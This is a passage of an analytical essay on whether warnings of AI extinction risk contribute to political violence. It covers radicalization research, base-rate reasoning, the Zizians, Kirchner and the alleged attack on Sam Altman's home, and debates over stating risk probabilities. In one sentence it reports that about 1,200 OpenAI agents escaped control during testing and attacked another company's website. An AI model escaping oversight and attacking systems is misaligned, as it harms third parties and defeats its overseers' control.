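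Surveys about political violence are more directly relevant. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,248 adults for *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, defining violence as force that could cause pain or injury. Of these adults, 35.6% thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of twenty political aims. Between 2% and 3% said they were very or completely willing to commit violence themselves for or against the government's enforcement of its policies.

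Even 2% is far more than the share who act. *Views of democracy and society and support for political violence* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey in which 1.1% of respondents thought it very or extremely likely that they would shoot someone within the next few years, in a situation where they thought political violence was justified. That is roughly 2.8 million of the country's 258 million or so adults. Far fewer Americans have shot anyone for political reasons since. Some respondents may never have met a situation that they thought justified it. Others were probably boasting or clicking carelessly, and even a few such answers can greatly inflate the estimate when the true figure is close to zero.

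Radicalization can mean coming to support violence for a cause or coming to commit it, and researchers increasingly study the two separately. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), the most comprehensive review, pooled 127 studies from democratic countries, published up to early 2020. It calculated separate correlations for attitudes (approving of violence), intentions (being willing to use it) and acts. Radical attitudes correlated with intentions at 0.48 and with acts at 0.30. Fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever act on them.

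The table gives some of the pooled correlations. A negative number means the factor goes with less radicalization, "uncertain" means the true value could easily be zero, and a dash means there was no pooled estimate.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling a duty to obey the law | −0.55 | – | −0.22 |
| Attachment to school | −0.13 | – | −0.11 |
| Education | −0.07 | −0.03 (uncertain) | −0.04 (uncertain) |
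| Being unemployed | 0.05 | 0.06 (uncertain) | 0.19 |
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 (uncertain) |
| Religious conversion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 (uncertain) |
| Friends who break rules or hold radical views | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | – | 0.28 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Excuses for wrongdoing, including violence | 0.32 | 0.36 | – |
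| Belief that a powerful outside group threatens one's own group's survival | 0.35 | 0.26 | – |

Most of the strongest correlates of acts are also correlates of ordinary crime. Previous imprisonment had the highest figure of all, 0.63, and recent job loss had 0.37, though each comes from only two estimates. Anger shows why the columns need to be separate. Angry people report being much more willing to use violence, but the link between anger and actual violence is too uncertain to rely on.

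The review does not include apocalyptic belief among its factors, and the closest one is the last in the table. A warning that a few companies are about to kill everyone resembles it, with the developers as the powerful outsiders and humanity as the group under threat. This gives some reason to expect that such a warning could make violence seem more acceptable to some listeners, but the review has no figure for whether people with this belief go on to attack anyone. People who felt little attachment to life also approved of violence more (0.41, from three estimates), which is a reason to take despair seriously.

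The protective factors are mostly weak. For acts, the review found small negative correlations with respect for the law, attachment to school and parents' involvement. For attitudes, it found small negative correlations with satisfaction with life (−0.19), trust in institutions (−0.17) and social support (−0.12). Feeling that one has political influence had almost no correlation with attitudes (−0.05, and uncertain), which fits poorly with the popular idea that people turn to violence because they feel unheard. A separate review of family factors, *Is radicalization a family issue?*, found less radicalization among people committed to their families and more among those with extremist relatives.

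Of the 206 samples behind these correlations, 186 came from studies that measured everything at one time, so they cannot show what came first. There is also much less evidence on acts than on attitudes. Many of the studies of acts compared known terrorists with non-violent radicals or the general public, so attackers made up a far larger share of those samples than of any real population. A correlation of 0.35 with a criminal record therefore doesn't mean that a person with a record is likely to attack anyone.

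### A contest between risk factors

Many of the factors overlap, since an angry person is also likely to feel wronged and be deeply committed to a cause. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, took the twelve strongest correlates of intentions from the 2021 review and tested them against one another. They surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries and asked how willing they were to use violence for their party or religion.

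Three factors stood out once the researchers had allowed for the overlap. The first was moral neutralization, or finding justifications for violence that one would otherwise think wrong. The second was obsessive passion, a rigid commitment to a cause that a person can't give up even when it damages the rest of their life. The third was a feeling that one's group suffers discrimination. Knowing which cause people supported added little. Harmonious passion, in which people care about a cause but keep it in balance with the rest of their lives, had no stable link with willingness to use violence.

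The team also questioned 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. Moral neutralization and obsessive passion were again associated with greater willingness to use violence, but the association with discrimination was weaker and might have been zero.

Applying this to people who might attack has two problems. First, in most countries the team recruited supporters of the governing party, who have less reason than most people to want a revolt. Second, we would expect people who find violence justifiable to say they are more willing to use it, because the two questions are nearly the same. The result for obsessive passion is more informative because the definition of passion does not include violence.

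The discrimination finding is probably the least relevant to people who fear AI, because extinction would kill everyone. The other two findings apply more easily. "Everyone will die" is about as strong a premise as there is for an argument that normal moral rules no longer apply. A person who thinks there are only a few years left may feel that they have no right to spend any of that time on anything other than AI risk. A speaker can believe that the risk is enormous and still reject both conclusions, but listeners may draw them unless the speaker explicitly rejects them.

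### Mental illness and lone attackers

Wolfowicz and colleagues found a small correlation (0.16) between mental illness and radical acts, but it comes from two estimates that lumped different conditions together. Depression had no correlation with radical attitudes (0.00, across ten estimates and 9,027 people), and anxiety had almost none. Negative emotion in general correlated with radical intentions at 0.47, but that figure comes from only 786 people, and the effect was weaker and less consistent in the 40-country contest. Someone who becomes depressed after reading about extinction risk may therefore need help, but the depression is not a sign that they approve of violence.

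The review did not treat lone attackers separately, and they seem to differ from members of terrorist groups. In the best-known comparison, Emily Corner and Paul Gill reported in 2015 that about a third of the lone attackers they studied had a history of mental illness, compared with only a few percent of group members. Part of the difference may be that groups turn away recruits who seem unstable. Reporters and lawyers also look harder for a diagnosis when a person has acted alone. Most of the lone attackers had no recorded mental illness. Roughly one in five American adults has a mental illness in any given year, and nearly all of them are harmless, so a diagnosis alone is very little help in predicting who will attack.

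Someone who attacks alone may also have had contact with extremists. Online contact with extremists had a correlation of 0.31 with acts, again based on two estimates, about the same as the correlation for having radical or rule-breaking friends.

### Why belief is a poor test

Suppose a government wanted to find future attackers among the third of US adults who expect the world to end in their lifetime, about 86.11 million of 258.33 million people. Suppose also that 100 of them will commit an attack because of that belief. The true number is unknown but probably lower. Finally, suppose the government had a test that correctly identified 99% of attackers and 99% of harmless people. Nothing in the radicalization research comes close to that accuracy.

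| | Will attack | Will not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test flags them** | 99 | 861,099 | 861,198 |
| **Test clears them** | 1 | 85,248,801 | 85,248,802 |
| **Total** | 100 | 86,109,900 | 86,110,000 |

The test catches 99 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 1% of everyone else, which is 861,099 people, so it makes more errors than classifying all 86 million people as harmless would. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is 99 ÷ 861,198, or about 0.01%, so the police would have to investigate roughly 8,700 people to find one attacker.

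The conclusion doesn't depend much on the guess of 100 attackers. With 1,000 attackers, about one flagged person in 870 would be dangerous, and with 10,000, about one in 88. If there were 100 attackers and the police wanted half of the people they investigated to be attackers, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 870,000.

The same problem arises with checklists for dangerous groups, but it is far worse here because attackers are much rarer among individual believers. It also does the same harm. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that flagging too many people can stigmatize whole communities and make radicalization more likely. Flagging someone who has bought a weapon and named a target is less likely to be a mistake, since very few harmless people do both.

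Speakers have reason to worry even though almost none of their listeners are dangerous. If a warning reached all 86 million of these people and raised each one's chance of committing an attack by one in ten million, the expected result would be eight or nine more attacks. No survey could detect so small a change, and nobody could say which listeners it would affect.

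## Violence and threats linked to fear of AI

People who argue that fear of AI is leading to violence usually point to three cases. Authorities link a group called the Zizians to six deaths. Sam Kirchner, who helped found a protest group, disappeared in November 2025 after reportedly abandoning nonviolence. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of trying to kill Sam Altman in April 2026. Only the third case is an alleged attack on someone who builds AI. Most of the defendants deny the charges, so much of what follows is allegation.

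### The Zizians

The Zizians take their name from Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s hoping to work on AI risk. Several other members met through the AI safety world and then fell out with it. In 2019 LaSota and three friends, wearing robes and masks, blocked the entrance to a retreat of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with close ties to AI safety researchers. Police arrested all four.

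AI was only one of the Zizians' concerns. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describes them as young computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and gender identity as well as AI. The six deaths happened in four incidents.

| Date and place | Who died | What the authorities say happened | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
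| **November 2022, California** | A member of the group | Tenants attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot one of them | A dispute over unpaid rent |
| **31 December 2022, Pennsylvania** | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter Michelle, a member, and at least one other person killed them at home | Unknown; she was estranged from them |
| **January 2025, California** | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder, a man with links to the group, stabbed him | To stop him testifying about the 2022 attack, according to prosecutors |
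| **January 2025, Vermont** | David Maland, a US border agent, and a member of the group | Another member, Teresa Youngblut, opened fire when agents stopped her car | Unknown; possibly to avoid arrest |

Nothing in these charges suggests that any of the killings was about AI. The four victims from outside the group were a landlord, a married couple and a border agent. A group killing to prevent extinction would presumably have targeted people who build AI. The Zajkos died a few hours after Rita Zajko texted her daughter that she was sorry about their rift. After his arrest, Snyder dictated an open letter to Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer on extinction from AI, but the letter was mainly about eating animals.

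Fear of AI may still have mattered indirectly. It helps explain how some of these people met, and someone who thinks the fate of the world depends on a few clear-sighted people may find it easier to cut off their family and friends. Former acquaintances also describe a rule never to give in to a threat, whatever the consequences, because giving in invites more threats. The group seems to have taken this rule from decision theory, the study of rational choice, which is popular in AI safety circles. Such a rule would explain armed resistance to a landlord or a border agent much better than any belief about AI does.

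The Zizians closely resemble the dangerous cases in Wessinger's research. Some members lived in trucks and had broken with their parents, and LaSota's writings treat eating meat as a monstrous crime, which would make most people guilty. Each violent incident also created a new danger for the group. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders killed partly to keep earlier deaths secret, and prosecutors allege something similar about the killing of Lind. With so many other risk factors present, it's impossible to tell whether beliefs about AI contributed to the violence. The evidence doesn't show that warnings about AI caused these deaths or made them more likely, or even that the killers cited such warnings as a reason.

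Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, reports that a Pennsylvania prosecutor announced two counts of first-degree murder against Michelle Zajko in June 2026. She denies killing her parents, and has suggested in court filings that her father may have shot her mother and then himself. She is also charged with providing the gun that killed Maland. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. The charges against LaSota in Maryland concern guns, drugs and trespassing, not murder. LaSota's lawyers say that their client rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that the friends are a cult. In November 2026 Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported that LaSota would act as her own lawyer in the federal gun case.

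### Sam Kirchner

Stop AI is a small Bay Area group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and says it is nonviolent. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and Kirchner was due in court on 21 November 2025 over one of the blockades. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes the press release for that morning, in which Kirchner said that allowing OpenAI to develop superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of the people he loved and everyone else on earth.

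Earlier in the week of his hearing, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another leader of Stop AI, during an internal dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that Kirchner had also suggested abandoning nonviolence. Members of the group told the police they were worried about what he might do, but nothing came of the call. They decided to expel him and thought they had the situation under control. When he missed his hearing, they went to his apartment and found it unlocked and empty. They called the police again and warned AI companies that he might be dangerous, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

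The Kirchner case consists of one alleged assault on a colleague, a reported change of mind and a disappearance. It is not publicly known why he left or what he intended. He may have meant to hurt someone and then decided against it, he may have harmed himself, or he may have run away from a trial and a ruined friendship. People who cite him as an example of AI-related terrorism assume that he meant to hurt someone.

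Techdirt blames "doomer rhetoric" for radicalizing Kirchner. The press release does show that he expected extinction and held OpenAI responsible, and he cited those beliefs at least as a reason for protesting. But other people in Stop AI believed the same things. Guido Reichstadter, another founder, was due to appear in court with him that morning. In early December Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI, a peaceful act even if it was a crime. The two men shared a message, a group and much the same legal trouble, so these cannot by themselves explain why Kirchner reportedly gave up on nonviolence.

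If AI development is like the murder of everyone you love, then nonviolence needs a separate justification, because most people think it is acceptable to use force against a murderer. Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence served that purpose. Kirchner reportedly dropped the commitment, and there is no sign that he dropped the comparison. This is one plausible way for a message to raise the chance of violence in a group that rejects it, but it is only a hypothesis, and the little published information about Kirchner's state of mind cannot confirm that it happened in his case.

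The group had some of the features that Taylor credited for Earth First!'s restraint. Its members knew each other well, argued openly about tactics and were willing to go to the police about one of their founders, which Aum's members probably wouldn't have done. But removing Kirchner also gave the people most likely to notice a change in him less reason to see him, and he vanished within days.

### Daniel Moreno-Gama

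Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Authorities say that less than an hour later, Moreno-Gama went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives.

Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the attack on Altman's home, and that the state charges against Moreno-Gama include attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device. He also faces federal charges. In May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. The district attorney, Brooke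 Jenkins, calls the attack an attempt on Altman's life. Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, calls it "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

On 8 July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August 2026 to determine whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. As of 8 July, no court had ruled on the evidence.

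Moreno-Gama had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. He had also posted 34 messages on the public Discord chat server of PauseAI, a campaign that rejects violence and wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Moderators issued warnings there. The terrorism researcher Mauro Lubrano writes in *War Against Technology* (2026) that Moreno-Gama had also called for attacks on technology executives like the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, which prosecutors accuse Luigi Mangione of committing. If this report is right, the call would count as what threat specialists call leakage, meaning signs of violent intent that a person gives to others before acting.

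The Discord messages are weak evidence about PauseAI's influence. Anyone can join a public server, and posting 34 messages does not make someone part of a community. He may have picked up his fear there or brought it with him. The moderators' warnings may have deterred him for a while, but there's no way to know.

His lawyers have offered a different explanation since his first appearance in court. In April they said he had been having an acute mental health crisis. By July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Ward was saying that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that he has a diagnosis qualifying him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution so that the defendant can get treatment, though the defence was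 not asking for it at that point. Ward has an obvious interest in this account, and the diagnosis doesn't prove that the defendant was psychotic on the night of the attack, but it does give the claim some support beyond a lawyer's word.

Psychosis and fear of extinction could both have played a part. People often take the content of their delusions from what those around them talk about. If Moreno-Gama had never heard of extinction risk, he might have fixed on another threat and target, or stayed at home. Months of dread may also have helped make him ill. Prosecutors say he had a list of targets and went to two places connected with OpenAI, which suggests some planning, but people in a psychotic state can plan.

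Of the three cases, this one has the strongest link to warnings about extinction. If the writings are his, he cited the danger, and his beliefs about AI probably explain why he chose Altman. That would not show that warnings caused the attack. The radical environmental papers that Kaczynski read likewise affected whom he attacked, long after he had begun sending bombs.

Lubrano writes that Mangione's alleged attack influenced Altman's attacker. The evidence is that the suspect referred to it, which is also the only kind of evidence that warnings of extinction influenced him. Anyone who blames warnings about AI for the attack on Altman because the suspect repeated them should also blame the coverage that made Mangione famous. It would be more consistent to treat the warnings and Mangione's alleged attack as things he cited, and to wait for evidence about when he first thought of violence and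 what he was reading at the time.

He seems to have acted alone, although the police have had doubts. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if she did help with the attack, the usual picture of him as an isolated young man who read too much about AI would need revising.

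### Attacks with other motives

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". The Soufan Center (2026), which researches security threats, describes both attacks as violent anti-AI rhetoric spilling over into the targeting of individuals. Gibson had backed a data centre in his district less than a week before the shooting, and residents had been protesting about its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. Anger about the building project seems a more likely motive than preventing extinction, since a city councillor has almost no influence over whether anyone builds superintelligence, though nobody can be sure of the motive from a note alone.

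Lubrano places both attacks in a much longer history of what he calls anti-technology extremism. These extremists see modern technology as a single system that threatens humanity and the planet. They attack people who represent the system, such as scientists and chief executives, to set an example for others. They also attack the infrastructure it runs on, such as power lines, in the hope of bringing it down. Since 2011, a German anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks, mostly on infrastructure such as power lines and railways. A network in Latin America has claimed 48 attacks, including the killing of a nanotechnology researcher in Mexico.

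Most of the recent incidents on his list are about something other than extinction from AI.

| Date | Target | Stated or apparent grievance |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2025** | Building site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France | The owner's alleged role in surveillance and the war in Gaza |
| **January 2026** | Power cables in Berlin; 45,000 homes lost electricity | Fossil fuels and the energy used by AI data centres |
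| **6 April 2026** | Councillor's home in Indianapolis | A planned data centre |
| **7 April 2026** | Building site of a university technology centre in Pisa, Italy | Links between research and war |
| **7 April 2026** | Electrical facilities near Bourges, France | Power supply to arms factories |
| **10 April 2026** | Altman's home in San Francisco | Extinction from AI |

Anarchist groups claimed the four European attacks. Lubrano says calling the whole list a coordinated campaign would be misleading, and notes that the American cases seem to involve individuals without ties to any network or ideology. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also warns that two incidents do not establish a unified movement.

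Lubrano describes anti-technology extremism as apocalyptic, but its adherents want different things from people who fear AI. Anarcho-primitivists, who want people to return to life before industry or even before farming, object to technology in general and may welcome its collapse. Many people who fear extinction from AI work in technology, like most of it, and want one kind of AI development to stop or slow down. An attack that blacks out part of Berlin would do almost nothing to achieve that. One person could still hold both fears. In April 2026, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome who allegedly ran an Instagram account with over 200,000 followers and called for the destruction of technological society. Some of those followers may well worry about AI too.

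GNET (2026), a research network that studies how extremists use technology, sees the attack on Altman's home as part of a quiet escalation of anti-technology violence. Lubrano also expects escalation, but notes that there is no comprehensive database of these attacks and that existing databases often classify them as anarchist or environmentalist, for example. Without a count, it's hard to know whether attacks are becoming more common or journalists have started to notice them. Reporters who ignored a burnt substation in 2023 would probably mention it now in an article about the attack on Altman's home.

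### Why fear of AI might lead to violence

A rival explanation is the "accountability gap" described in a study that Lubrano cites. When an algorithm refuses someone's benefits or takes over their job, often nobody clearly made the decision. According to the study's prediction, people will then turn their anger on whoever or whatever they can find, such as a well-known executive or the local data centre. If this is right, the violence comes mostly from what AI does to people, and warnings about extinction contribute little.

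The theory fits Indianapolis fairly well, where residents could not vote on the AI boom but knew where their councillor lived. It fits the Altman case poorly, because the companies say openly what they are trying to build and who is in charge, so someone who fears extinction isn't looking for a person to blame for a harm that nobody chose. The harm is also still in the future. The same study therefore treats fear of extinction separately, and suggests that it becomes dangerous when people find the threat credible and believe that no legitimate way to stop it remains. Anyone convinced by an honest warning meets the first condition, so a speaker may be able to do more about the second.

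Neither version explains why violence is so rare. Hundreds of millions of people have some grievance against AI and only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone, so the grievance can be at most a background condition. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, McCabe (2026) uses history to examine how and why new terrorist causes emerge. This seems a better starting point than the details of any one suspect, because a single attacker can hold nearly any set of beliefs, while a terrorist cause needs people who praise the attack, copy it and recruit others. Lubrano worries most that the attack on Altman's home will inspire imitators, as he thinks Mangione's alleged attack did.

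### How much one attack can tell us

Suppose the attack on Altman's home was the only attack on a person in a given year that was motivated by fear of extinction from AI. If such attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one every forty years to five or six a year. If attackers copy each other, the uncertainty is larger. A single attack is therefore too little evidence to conclude either that a wave is coming or that the attack was a fluke.

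Showing that warnings had changed the rate of attacks would be even harder. If warnings doubled the rate from one attack a year to two, a researcher would need about 23 years of records from before the warnings and another 23 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. AI companies and their critics will have changed greatly long before then.

The count also depends on which incidents it includes. Two days after the firebombing, San Francisco police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a gun, after someone allegedly fired a shot toward Altman's house. Negligent discharge means firing a gun carelessly, and nobody has shown that either person cared about AI, so the motive is unknown. Some accounts still list the incident with the firebombing as part of a pattern. A total that combined the attack on Altman's home with this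 incident, the Indianapolis shooting and the six deaths linked to the Zizians would be alarming, but nearly all of it would have no known connection with fear of extinction.

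## Stating the probability of extinction

Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone can give their real estimate, soften it with a lower number or a vaguer word, or leave extinction out and talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs. People who worry about AI disagree about which is right, partly because they have different views of honesty and make different guesses about how audiences react. Researchers have begun to test how audiences react, but not yet whether the messages make people more willing to support violence.

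### The dispute over softening

Abrams argues for less apocalyptic language on grounds of public safety. She thinks that people who believe the end is close tolerate more risk and are more willing to support or take extreme action. She compares them with followers of the Islamic State, which used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality, and says that ordinary ethical rules stop applying in the last days. If she is right, a speaker can do harm without inciting anyone, because a few listeners will decide for themselves that the coming end of the world justifies extreme action. She also criticizes AI companies, saying that executives who warn of disaster while racing to build the technology frighten the public without showing that anyone is dealing with the problem.

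This is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. The survey research on end-of-world beliefs measured support for policies such as martial law, not willingness to hurt anyone. Abrams also counts Altman's remark to a Senate subcommittee as apocalyptic: "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". That is a very mild warning, and a speaker who had to avoid it could hardly warn of anything.

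In support, Abrams quotes Amodei, who in January 2026 called for a discussion of AI risk that is "sober, fact-based, and well equipped to survive changing tides". The last phrase suggests a practical reason for sobriety, since policies made in a panic may not outlast it. But Amodei wasn't asking for lower numbers, and his own estimate of the chance of disaster has gone as high as 25%. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei's advice is therefore compatible with stating a frightening estimate with full candour, as long as the speaker does so soberly.

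The main objection to softening an estimate is that it deceives people. If a surgeon thinks an operation has a 20% chance of killing the patient but mentions only "some risks", the patient can't make an informed decision. Voters deciding how to regulate AI are in a similar position. A softened statement can mislead even when it is true. If a researcher who thinks the probability of extinction is 30% says it is "at least 1%", most listeners will think the researcher's estimate is close to 1%.

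Softening the estimate may also defeat its purpose if people find out. Axios traced the September panic to millions of people discovering that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Many of those researchers had discussed these odds publicly for years, so concealment can't fully explain the panic. But someone who learns that experts are more worried than they let on has reason to distrust the next reassurance.

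Some people outside the industry want more alarm. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) calls for fear and aggressive regulation, citing events that others can check. In one, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the company's control during testing and attacked the website of another company, Hugging Face. Such events are a better basis for alarm than a famous person's probability estimate, though an escape from a test is far from extinction.

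A speaker can honestly use a low number by presenting it as a premise. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that the stakes are high enough for this chance to justify caution. A speaker could similarly say of extinction, "Even if the chance is only 1%, that is an expected loss of about 80 million lives." Someone who privately believes the chance is 20% can say this without hiding their view, provided they give their own figure when asked.

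### The charge of hype

Critics of the industry think the argument over numbers misses the point. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that AI companies have imposed the whole story. He says they have encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us cannot understand, in which the danger is further proof of their brilliance. Journalists, he says, treat the people who build AI as authorities on what it will do and hardly ask how they know. Ball says the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" rather than the probabilities, so lowering the estimate from 20% to 5% would not satisfy him. The editors of *Nature* made a related complaint in 2023, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

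The companies do have a financial motive to publicize the danger. When Hubinger published his estimate, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. Some people took his post for fear marketing, while others thought it was a terrible blunder. Coxon had less to gain. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger.

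*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the charge that talk of extinction is hype. For the charge to hold, the talk must increase investment or give technology executives more prominence, and this must draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions each step. Even if every step holds, the talk could be useful to companies and still be true. But listeners are entitled to know about the motive, so anyone who works for an AI company or owns shares in one should say so when giving an estimate.

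### The Coxon post

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. The next day Hubinger agreed with Coxon, gave his figure of over 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

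By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that a third researcher, Mrinank Sharma, reached about a million when he left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril".

The posts left out most of what a reader would need to interpret the number. Coxon and Hubinger wrote about AI killing everyone, while Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote about extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Hubinger did not say whether his figure assumed that governments would do nothing, or how he arrived at it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that the figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. It also said that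 many serious researchers put the risk far lower, but far more people saw the posts than the article.

Specialists and the public also understand the number differently. According to Axios, "10%" can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside the industry compare it with risks they know, and few would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Their reading is reasonable, so researchers who mean "I have no idea, but I can't rule it out" should say that.

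In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport took the estimate as a threat, meaning that Anthropic's staff thought they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no intention of stopping. He also thought the real danger was much narrower than "AI" and came from agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thought the companies would lose almost nothing by no longer developing these. If Hubinger had named the systems he feared, the two might have argued about those systems instead. In the comments on Newport's post, one reader wrote of feeling powerless, and another advised people to work out their personal response to extinction. Two comments are too few to show how the public reacted, but a careful speaker would want to avoid provoking reactions like these.

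In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of negligence and nothing for the public to do. Coxon addressed his main appeal to other AI researchers, but then went on a media tour. Forlini still thought Coxon was right to speak because he made it easier for other insiders to do the same.

People who favour candour can point to the political response. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But the blunt wording may not explain this response, since Leike's warning had been blunt too. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made the audience receptive by 2026. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call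 an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the reach of Coxon's warning is not evidence that he was right.

Nobody can predict which post will spread, and Coxon could reasonably have expected an audience like Leike's. So a researcher who states an estimate in public should write it for strangers, some of whom will see only that sentence.

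### How audiences respond

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Most of the roughly hour-long event was a conversation in which the moderator, physicist Greg Kestin, put counterarguments to Soares. The two polled the audience before and after, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the results for the 89 people who answered both times.

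The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven brackets and the median moved up by one bracket. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

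The participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their estimates were already about ten times the 5% median among AI researchers. The study had no control group, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from that of any wish to agree with the speaker. Soares co-wrote both the study and the book. The question behind the 70% figure covered disempowerment as well as extinction, as did the one in the 2023 survey, and participants were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

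The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. A good argument would have this effect, and so would a weak argument from a skilled speaker. Speakers should expect beginners to leave more confident than an hour on the subject justifies, and should tell them where the experts in the room would object.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about either present harms, such as bias, or AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely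 than existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and found no consistent sign that it does. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. A larger experiment did not reproduce this result. This is good evidence about what individuals worry about after reading a few headlines. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments do not show whether extinction talk affects funding or regulators' attention, which is what many critics mean by distraction.

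### Talking about nearer harms

Some people who take extinction seriously think campaigners should talk to the public about something else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The team also tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans, who saw them in sets of four and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

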